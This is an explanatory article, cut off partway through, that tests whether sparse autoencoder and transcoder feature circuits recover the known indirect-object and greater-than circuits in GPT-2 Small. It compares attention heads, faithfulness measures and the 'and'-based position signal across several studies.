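# Testing sparse dictionary circuits against known circuits in language models

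## Which circuits were already known, and what are feature dictionaries?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs from its internal parts. A central concept is the circuit, a small set of a model's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one task. In 2022 and 2023 researchers mapped two circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One circuit picks the right name to finish a sentence that mentions two people (the indirect object identification task, or IOI). The other finishes a span of years with an end year later than the start year (the greater-than task). The researchers mapped both circuits by intervening on attention heads and MLP layers, the two kinds of building block in each layer of the model.

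Sparse dictionary learning came into wide use on language models soon afterwards. It represents a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a surname or a year in a certain range, so that a circuit whose nodes are features (a feature circuit) explains more than a circuit of whole heads and layers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that this is hard to check, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, and finding them is the reason for training a dictionary. The IOI and greater-than circuits allow a partial check. Earlier work had established which components matter for these tasks and roughly what they do, so researchers could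 test whether a dictionary leads to the same account.

### The parts of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer with 12 heads, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither of them overwrites the vector: each adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer's two additions as

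$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $l$ is the layer, $t$ the token's position and $h$ the head. The attention term depends on all tokens up to $t$, the MLP term on token $t$ alone. Only attention heads, then, can move information from one word to another.

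An attention head determines where to attend separately from what to copy. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query more closely. It also computes a value vector at each of these positions, takes their weighted sum, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream at the current position. An intervention can therefore act on a head through its queries, keys or values. By convention, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

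Each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

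### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

Activation patching is the standard way to find out which components matter for a task. In the procedure described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt that differs in some chosen respect, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how much the output changes. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. If the two prompts have different names but the same grammar, patching finds where the model represents names. If the first prompt repeats a name and the second doesn't, patching finds the components that depend on the repetition.

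What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for the task, corrupting only one changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

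Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a specific alternative. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

All of these experiments need a measure of the model's output. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it only predicts that some name comes next, doesn't change this difference. The logit difference is also roughly linear in the residual stream, so each component's addition has about the same effect regardless of what other components add, which is not true of probabilities. However, a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's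 logit and so look like an improvement.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences that mention two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Mary, the name to predict, is the indirect object (IO), and John, the repeated name, is the subject (S). A third attribute, Pos, records which name comes first. The team generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

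A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To see how the model does it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a refinement they named path patching. In path patching, a changed activation reaches only chosen receivers, such as the logits or the queries of one later head, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs. They took the replacement activations from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no right answer. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

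On the example prompt, previous token heads at "went" write information about the word before it, "John". At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went" because the previous token heads wrote information about "John" there. Both kinds of head mark the second "John" as a repeat and add information about the first one's position. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and add this information to the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy what they attend to into the output.

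| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | the identity of the preceding word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | the same, by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
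| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | "to" → varies by head | mostly a name, chiefly when the name movers are out of action |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength, but it is good for the name movers, which place an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues fed name tokens directly into these heads, the same token was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Three of the heads in the table (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurred attention patterns, and the team labelled them "fuzzy" members of their classes. The team found the backup heads by accident when it knocked out all three name movers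 at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why the negative name movers work against the right answer, suggesting that they might reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

What the S-inhibition heads write turned out to be two things at once. A token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, and a position signal carries information about where its first occurrence stands. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that reversed one signal and left the other alone. With the token signal reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. With the position signal reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Coding each signal as +1 when original and −1 when reversed (and the token signal as 0 when random), they could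 approximate all six combinations by

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. It also comes from further upstream. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads did at least 88% of the damage of altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

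Wang and colleagues left open what kind of position the signal encodes, and named this question among the most interesting directions for further work. They ruled out absolute position, since a longer opening to the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before, 3.57 after), and guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later used dictionary features to trace the signal to the word "and" in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

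To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the averages from the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance, which is its faithfulness. They left the MLP layers intact. Removing all MLP layers except the first turned the logit difference negative (−1.1), so the task depends on the later MLP layers, but the circuit does not specify what they do. MLP features in a feature circuit for IOI therefore cannot be matched against anything in the known circuit.

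### The greater-than circuit

MLP layers are at the centre of the other test case. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns in place of "war". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Since there are many right answers, a difference between two logits would not do. Instead they measured the probability difference, the total probability of valid end years minus the total for invalid ones:

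$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year. It runs from −1 to 1, and the model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

The corrupted prompts for path patching were copies with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. On these prompts, a component that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01, including many wrong ones. Patching each component's direct route to the logits had large effects for MLPs 8 to 11 and for head 9.1. MLPs cannot access earlier positions in the prompt, so other components must bring them the start year. Hanna and colleagues worked backwards again and found that MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, that MLP 9 depends on head 9.1, and that MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

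The seven heads attend from the end of the prompt to the start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, which translates an internal vector into scores for words. This technique is called the logit lens. The top token was the start year itself, so the heads bring "32" to the last position and the comparison happens afterwards. The logit lens also showed that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of exactly the years above the start year. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after it, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and works mainly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through the other MLPs reduced it by 39%.

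Hanna and colleagues then examined the individual neurons in MLP 10, which acts mostly on the logits directly. They patched each of its 3,072 neurons separately and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the cutoff has to move with the start year. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so its pattern of effects across the possible end years stays the same for every start year. Only a combination of neurons can move the cutoff. One of the top ten neurons raises the logits of late end years for every start year, and another lowers the logits of all end years when the start year falls in the last decade or so of the century. Summing the effects of the top ten gives a rough version of greater-than, and summing those of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

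To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave corrupted input to everything outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (the two rounded percentages give about 89.0%). When only the circuit received the corrupted prompt, the probability difference was −36.6%. The start years lie in order along a curve in the inputs to the MLPs. Removing the dimensions that show this order barely changed performance, although the order looks like the structure that a comparison of numbers would use. The known circuit therefore shows where information about the start year travels and which layers use it, but not in what form they use it.

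The figures of 87% and 89.5% look alike and do not measure quite the same thing. One is a share of a logit difference after mean ablation of heads, the other a share of a probability difference after corrupting inputs along paths. Work on feature circuits often uses a third version. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

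$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the performance measure, $m(C)$ its value with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ its value with everything ablated. Subtracting $m(\emptyset)$ removes credit for whatever the model would score with no information about the particular prompt. A comparison between a feature circuit and a known one has to settle on one of these definitions before the numbers mean much.

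### Why heads and neurons came under doubt

Both circuits use whole heads or whole MLP layers as their nodes. This is a natural choice because the model's architecture already defines these components, but a component may have more than one role. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 appear in both circuits, as induction heads that register a repeated name in one and as carriers of a start year in the other. Head 10.2 is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues found that it also copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and helps to complete web addresses, and that ablating it hurt performance on each of these two tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated roles polysemantic.

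Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads do at least two different tasks. They looked at the ten dictionary features most closely tied to each head and found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. Because the estimate uses dictionary features to judge heads, it is not independent evidence that features are a better unit than heads. It also depends on human judgement of which features are related. The experiment on head 10.2 used no dictionary, so its result is firmer, but it covers only one head.

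Neurons have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that superposition is the cause. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a model needs more features than that, it can assign them to directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Under this hypothesis, a single neuron takes part in many features and a single feature is spread over many neurons, so neither heads nor neurons are the right units to study. The case against neurons is not settled, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues the opposite in its title.

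### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that are rarely active, one can try to find them by looking for a set of directions from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. In the version that Makelov and colleagues use, it takes an activation $a$ with $n$ numbers and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

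$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f$ has $m$ entries, usually many more than $n$, and each entry is the activation of one feature: how strongly that feature is present on this token. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. So $\hat{a}$, the reconstruction, is a sum of feature directions weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training minimises

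$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

over a large number of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The feature directions have length one, since otherwise the network could evade the penalty with long directions and tiny activations.

This training does not specify which concepts, such as names or years, the features should represent. Researchers work out what a feature represents after training by looking at the text on which it is active and at its effect on the output. For example, one feature that Kissane and colleagues describe is active on "aged 16 to" and makes the model more likely to predict "17".

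An SAE can be trained on the residual stream, MLP outputs or attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer into one vector before training, in case a feature is spread over several heads. The SAEs averaged between 3 and 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. When one SAE's reconstruction replaced the real attention output, the model kept between 76% and 99% of its predictive ability, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting that output to zero.

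The shortfall is the error term. For any activation $x$, with feature directions $v_i$ and a constant $b$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2 Small, it made up 1 to 15% of the variance. A researcher has to decide what to do with it. Adding it back leaves the model's computation exactly as it was, but then part of the computation runs through something that nobody has interpreted. Leaving it out gives a cleaner test and a damaged model. Marks and colleagues keep the error terms as nodes of their circuits, next to the features. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance on a grammar task suffered badly, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm, and *RelP* (2025) found the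 same pattern with another method for selecting the nodes.

SAEs have a further limitation that matters for circuits. They describe what is present at one point in the model and not how the model got from one point to the next. Between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it lie thousands of neurons, and the strength of the connection between the two features changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP instead of describing its output. In the formulation of Dunefsky and colleagues it takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

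$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

with the training loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

The formulas are nearly those of the SAE. The difference is the target, which is now the MLP's output and not the network's own input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, on the same token, is a simple product:

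$$z^{(l,i)}(x) \left( f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \right)$$

The activation on the left depends on the prompt, but the bracket on the right depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The bracket multiplies the direction that the earlier feature writes by the direction that the later feature reads.

A transcoder also has an error term, $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, and the choice of whether to include it became more pressing when researchers began to replace all the MLPs at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They use the resulting replacement model to build attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributes to later features and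 to the output on a single prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the reconstructions, from a local one, which adds the error back to recover the original MLP outputs.

### Four senses of recovering a known circuit

A claim that a feature circuit recovers the IOI or greater-than circuit can mean any of four things, and success in one sense does not guarantee success in another.

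The least demanding is that the feature circuit points to the same components. For attention SAEs this is easy to read off. Since Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the joined outputs of 12 heads, each feature direction $d_i$ splits into 12 slices, and the length of slice $k$ as a share of the total,

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_{j} \|d_{i,j}\|_2}$$

measures how far the feature belongs to head $k$. Transcoders lend themselves to a similar check. On a greater-than prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues traced the most important paths and found that they ran through head 9.1 into MLP 10, both of which are in the circuit of Hanna and colleagues. Agreement of this kind concerns location only. If head 10.2 does several jobs, a feature tied to head 10.2 may have to do with web addresses and not with names.

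A feature circuit can also carry the same variables as the known circuit. For IOI these are IO, S and Pos, and they should appear in the same places as in the known circuit, such as S and Pos in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. Makelov and colleagues check this by scoring how closely the prompts on which a feature is active match the prompts that have some property, such as "the indirect object is Mary". The score is high if the feature is active on most of the prompts with the property and on few others. A low score is harder to interpret, because a dictionary might divide the same information in a different but equally valid way. The dictionary might even be right where the known circuit is vague, as with the position signal.

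Another test is whether the feature circuit preserves the behaviour when used alone. Marks and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and compute faithfulness. Makelov and colleagues replace activations at places in the IOI circuit with their reconstructions and measure how much of the logit difference remains. They also run the reverse test, which removes the reconstruction and keeps only the average activation plus the error term. If the dictionary has captured what the task needs, this should impair performance as much as mean ablation does. Neither of their tests evaluates individual features, so a dictionary that reconstructed activations perfectly but mixed names and positions in every feature would pass both.

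Finally, editing the features should change the behaviour as predicted. Cunningham and colleagues give the basic operation. Take the feature activations $\bar{c}_j$ from a prompt with a different indirect object, and shift the residual stream $x$ of the original prompt by the difference in a chosen set $F$ of features:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

where $c_j$ are the activations on the original prompt and $f_j$ the feature directions. If the features in $F$ carry the name, the model should now predict the other name. Makelov and colleagues compare the effect of such an edit with the effect of replacing the whole activation, and they keep count of how many features the edit changes and how large the change is. Without that count the test would be too easy, since an edit that swaps out nearly everything will work with any dictionary that reconstructs well.

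## Do SAE circuits find the heads known to solve indirect object identification?

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced the IOI task through GPT-2 Small as a graph of dictionary features, from the words of the prompt to the predicted name. They reported that their circuit agrees closely with the attention heads that Wang and colleagues found. The agreement is looser than their wording suggests, since only seven of the ten heads they list belong to the earlier circuit. They also reported that two prompts differing only in the order of the names use the same heads but different features, which a circuit of whole heads cannot show. This result has independent support.

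For each of the 12 layers, they trained an SAE on the attention output and a transcoder (which they also call a Skip SAE) on the MLP. Each dictionary started with 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. They trained it on 1 billion tokens of web text, then discarded features that were very rarely or only weakly active. Depending on the layer, the attention SAEs had between 23 and 127 active features per token and captured 69 to 92% of the variance. The transcoders had between 20 and 95 and captured 73 to 94%. In 8 of the 12 layers, the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output better than an ordinary SAE did, and with fewer active features, even though its task is harder.

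### A linear graph for one prompt

In a linear system contributions simply add up, so it is easy to say how much each part contributed to a result. GPT-2 Small is not linear, and Ge and colleagues removed the obstacles one at a time. Every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input $x$ to any later component is a sum over the dictionaries $S$ that come before it:

$$x = \sum_{S} \left( \sum_i f_i^S d_i^S + \varepsilon^S \right) + p$$

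Here $f_i^S$ is a feature's activation, $d_i^S$ its direction, $\varepsilon^S$ the error term and $p$ the vector that encodes the token's position.

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders makes that part of the model linear on a single prompt. A transcoder contains a ReLU, which is not linear, but the inactive features can be left out, and the ReLU passes the input of the active ones through unchanged. Attention is not linear either, because a head uses the softmax function to turn its query-key scores into positive weights that sum to one. Ge and colleagues treat the weights computed on the prompt as constants, and the rest of the head's computation is already linear. *Circuit Tracing* takes the same step, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, and so do its successors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that in this method one feature affects another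 either through the residual stream alone or through a head's fixed matrices as well, and both routes are linear.

The activation of each feature $u$ is now a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features:

$$a_u = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v$$

Ge and colleagues stress that they compute these effects without approximation, whereas Marks and colleagues estimate them from gradients of nonlinear functions. The effects are exact within the graph, but the graph only approximates GPT-2 Small because Ge and colleagues delete all error terms before pruning. They did this because nobody can interpret the terms, although they knew that the terms help the model's performance. In the attention outputs alone, this discards between 8 and 31% of the variance, depending on the layer. Later work has mostly kept the errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, includes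 the reconstruction errors as nodes in the graph.

### Pruning during the backward pass

The graph for one prompt is still far too large to read. To reduce it, Ge and colleagues give each feature $v$ an attribution score with respect to an output $t$, here a logit:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

In a linear graph, this is the feature's total contribution to the logit over all routes. The usual procedure computes every score in one backward pass and then deletes all features that score below a threshold $\tau$. But the score of a feature that remains may depend on a route that the deletion cut.

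Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and an early feature contributes 0.2 to the logit through a later feature P and 0.9 through a later feature Q. Other inputs to Q contribute negatively, so Q's own score is only 0.4, which is below $\tau$, and the procedure deletes it. The early feature keeps its score of 1.1 and stays in the circuit, although its only remaining contribution is 0.2. Hierarchical Attribution, the method of Ge and colleagues, deletes features during the backward pass. It sets Q's gradient to zero when the pass reaches Q, so the early feature scores only 0.2 and is deleted too.

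They compared the two procedures on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. For circuits of equal size, Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the logit. Some of this advantage is built in, because the usual procedure keeps features that have no remaining path to the output. These features add to the circuit's size but not to the logit.

The recovered logit can be computed without running the model again. In a linear graph, the output equals the sum of the attribution scores of the starting nodes, which are the word and position embeddings once the errors are removed. Because nothing is ablated, the backup name movers don't compensate for missing heads, which would blur the result. But the score also assumes the attention weights of the intact model, and this is a large assumption for IOI because the S-inhibition heads in the known circuit change where the name movers attend. Once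 the name movers' attention is fixed on "Mary", the choice between the names is already made, so a pruned graph could recover the whole logit without including anything about how the model made that choice.

### Explaining where the heads attend

The choice between the names therefore has to come from a separate step. Before the softmax, the score with which a head at position $i$ attends to position $j$ is a product of the two residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. Ge and colleagues write both vectors as sums of features, and the score splits into one term for each pair:

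$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b + \dots$$

The dots stand for terms that involve errors or position. A large term means that feature $a$ at the attending position and feature $b$ at the attended position together draw the head's attention.

They first tried this on an ordinary case of induction, a text in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", head 5.1 attends to the first "M". The largest terms in its score pair a feature for the word "Web" with a feature that indicates the previous token was "Web". This is the mechanism that earlier work on induction heads described, stated in terms of features. The head copies information mostly from features for the letter "M". One of them accounts for 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", and the next seven account for another 33%.

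A list of the largest positive pairs can still leave out part of the explanation, because the softmax compares the scores of all positions. A head may attend to "Mary" because something raises the score of "Mary" or because something lowers the score of "John". *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which splits attention scores by another method, reports that a few strongly negative terms are important when a head does not attend to a token. This matters for IOI because the S-inhibition heads keep attention away from the repeated name.

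### Two name orders, two sets of features

Ge and colleagues interpreted two prompts in detail. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the second is the same except that it begins with "When Mary and John". GPT-2 Small completes both with "Mary".

When John comes first, the circuit runs through four groups of features. At "Mary", consecutive entity features mark the second member of an "A and B" pair. They combine features for "Mary" with features indicating that the previous word was "and". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to the "and" that followed the first "John". The resulting induction feature raises the logit of "and", although "and" does not come next here. At "to", a word that usually comes before a person or thing, an association feature uses this information to direct attention to the entity after "and". The name mover heads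 then attend to the consecutive entity features at "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

This route cannot work when Mary comes first, because "Mary" no longer follows "and". Nothing up to that point shows that a pair is beginning, and the feature active at "Mary" marks the first mention of a name or object that seems important. Ge and colleagues call it a centred entity feature. The word after the first "John" is now "went", where other features mark that an "A and B" pair has just ended. The induction heads move this information to the second "John", and at "to" a different association feature is used to find the entity before the "and".

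| Token | John first | Mary first |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | consecutive entity: the second of a pair | centred entity: an important first mention |
| Word after the first "John" | "and", preceded by "John" | "went", preceded by a pair joined by "and" |
| Second "John" | induction feature for "and" | induction feature for the pair |
| "to" | look for the entity after "and" | look for the entity before "and" |
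| Output | name mover feature | name mover feature |

Ge and colleagues write that the two circuits consist of completely different features, but their appendix describes several that play the same part in both. These are the features for "John", "and" and "Mary", those marking "John" as the previous word, those announcing an entity, and the name mover features. The circuits differ in the steps between, where the interpretation is also most tentative. Ge and colleagues call their account of the John-first prompt non-rigorous. For the Mary-first prompt, they write that the repeated "John" also suppresses the association feature of the other route, but their pruned graph cannot show this because it contains only active features with positive scores.

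Two prompts are limited evidence, and Ge and colleagues list dependence on particular inputs as a limitation. But Kissane and colleagues found the same division with dictionaries trained separately. They removed the features of their layer 5 attention SAE one at a time. Of the hundreds of features active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Two of these matter most when the repeated name comes first, and the third when it comes second. All three appeared to depend on an earlier "and", and changing the prompts confirmed that word's role.

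They also followed these features through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the queries of name mover 9.9, and measured their effect on that head's attention to the second name in the sentence. When Mary comes first, the second name is "John", the wrong answer, and the features lower the attention to it, as the label "S-inhibition" implies. When John comes first, the second name is "Mary", the right answer, and the features raise the attention to it. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts, while all terms involving an error explained about 15%. Wang and colleagues also used both name orders, but they gave each head the same role in both.

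### Ten heads beside the 26

The claim of close agreement is about the heads themselves. Ge and colleagues identified the pivotal heads in their circuit and assigned them to four of the seven classes that Wang and colleagues defined.

| Class | Wang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | none | none |
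| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none | none |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | none | none |
| Total | 26 | 10 | 7 |

Seven matches are far more than chance would produce, since ten heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would on average include fewer than two of the 26. All seven are also in the right class. However, Ge and colleagues knew the earlier circuit when they labelled their heads, so the test was not blind.

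Some of the three mismatches may be misprints. The appendix in which Ge and colleagues explain the two circuits can't be used to check this, because it lists features and their functions but no heads. Their numbering does not seem to be shifted, since most of the numbers fit and they identify 5.1 as an induction head, as Kissane and colleagues do. The most likely misprint is 4.1 for 4.11. Head 4.11 is one of the two strongest previous token heads on random text, and all ten of the features that Kissane and colleagues tied most closely to it fit that role. Head 7.6 is harder to judge because it is one digit away from two known S-inhibition heads, 7.9 and 8.6, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either. There is no similar correction for 3.2, which Kissane and colleagues associate with the subjects of predicates. It may really carry information about the previous word on these prompts.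 If 4.1 and 7.6 are both misprints, nine of the ten heads match.

That would still leave 17 of the 26 heads unaccounted for, though the method was unlikely to find some of them. Hierarchical Attribution keeps only features whose score exceeds a positive threshold, but the negative name movers have negative scores, and the backup heads contribute little while the name movers are intact. The reduced circuit that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline is a fairer standard. This 13-head circuit leaves out the negative and backup heads, keeps two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, and comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Ge and colleagues' list, as printed, contains seven of the 13 heads.

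The heads missing from these 13 matter to the circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24. When they kept only one of the four, it was 1.01 with head 8.10, 0.92 with 7.9, 0.86 with 8.6 and 0.43 with 7.3. Ge and colleagues list the weakest of the four but omit two stronger ones. They also omit name mover 10.0 and all the duplicate token heads.

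One possible reason is that the SAEs lose information. Kissane and colleagues gave up on a complete feature circuit for IOI because their SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 reconstructed the task's activations too poorly. They suspected that features for individual names are too numerous and too rare for an SAE to learn well. Ge and colleagues' SAEs have five to six times as many active features in layers 7 to 10 and preserve more of the model's predictive ability there. They still leave 16 to 21% of the variance in those layers unexplained, and head 10.0's contribution might be in that remainder. This explanation is less convincing for head 8.6, because Kissane and colleagues could describe much of its influence on name mover 9.9 with a handful of features. Ge and colleagues may have left out head 8.6 only because they did not consider it pivotal. They give no criterion for that choice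 and do not rank the heads they left out.

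## What did SAE features show about the position signal that heads had not?

Wang and colleagues had shown that induction and duplicate token heads send the rest of the IOI circuit information about where the repeated name first appeared, but not how these heads encode it. In June 2024, Kissane and colleagues found SAE features suggesting that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Their experiments without SAEs then confirmed that "and" matters. Their numbers don't fully support their stronger claim that the signal contains only the relation to "and".

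The study of heads had missed this for two reasons. All 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used join the two names with "and", so none of their prompts could show what happens without it. Also, in both name orders, an induction head at the second "John" attends to whatever word followed the first "John", and only the content of its output differs.

### From a feature back to heads and words

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on general web text, so nothing in the training singled out IOI prompts or the order of names. To find out which heads write a feature, they compare the lengths of its slices, one per head. Take a layer with three heads whose outputs have two numbers each, and a feature with the direction

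$$d = (0.48,\ 0.64 \mid 0.36,\ 0.48 \mid 0,\ 0)$$

The slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 1.4. The first head's share is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, the second head's is 43%, and the third has no part in the feature.

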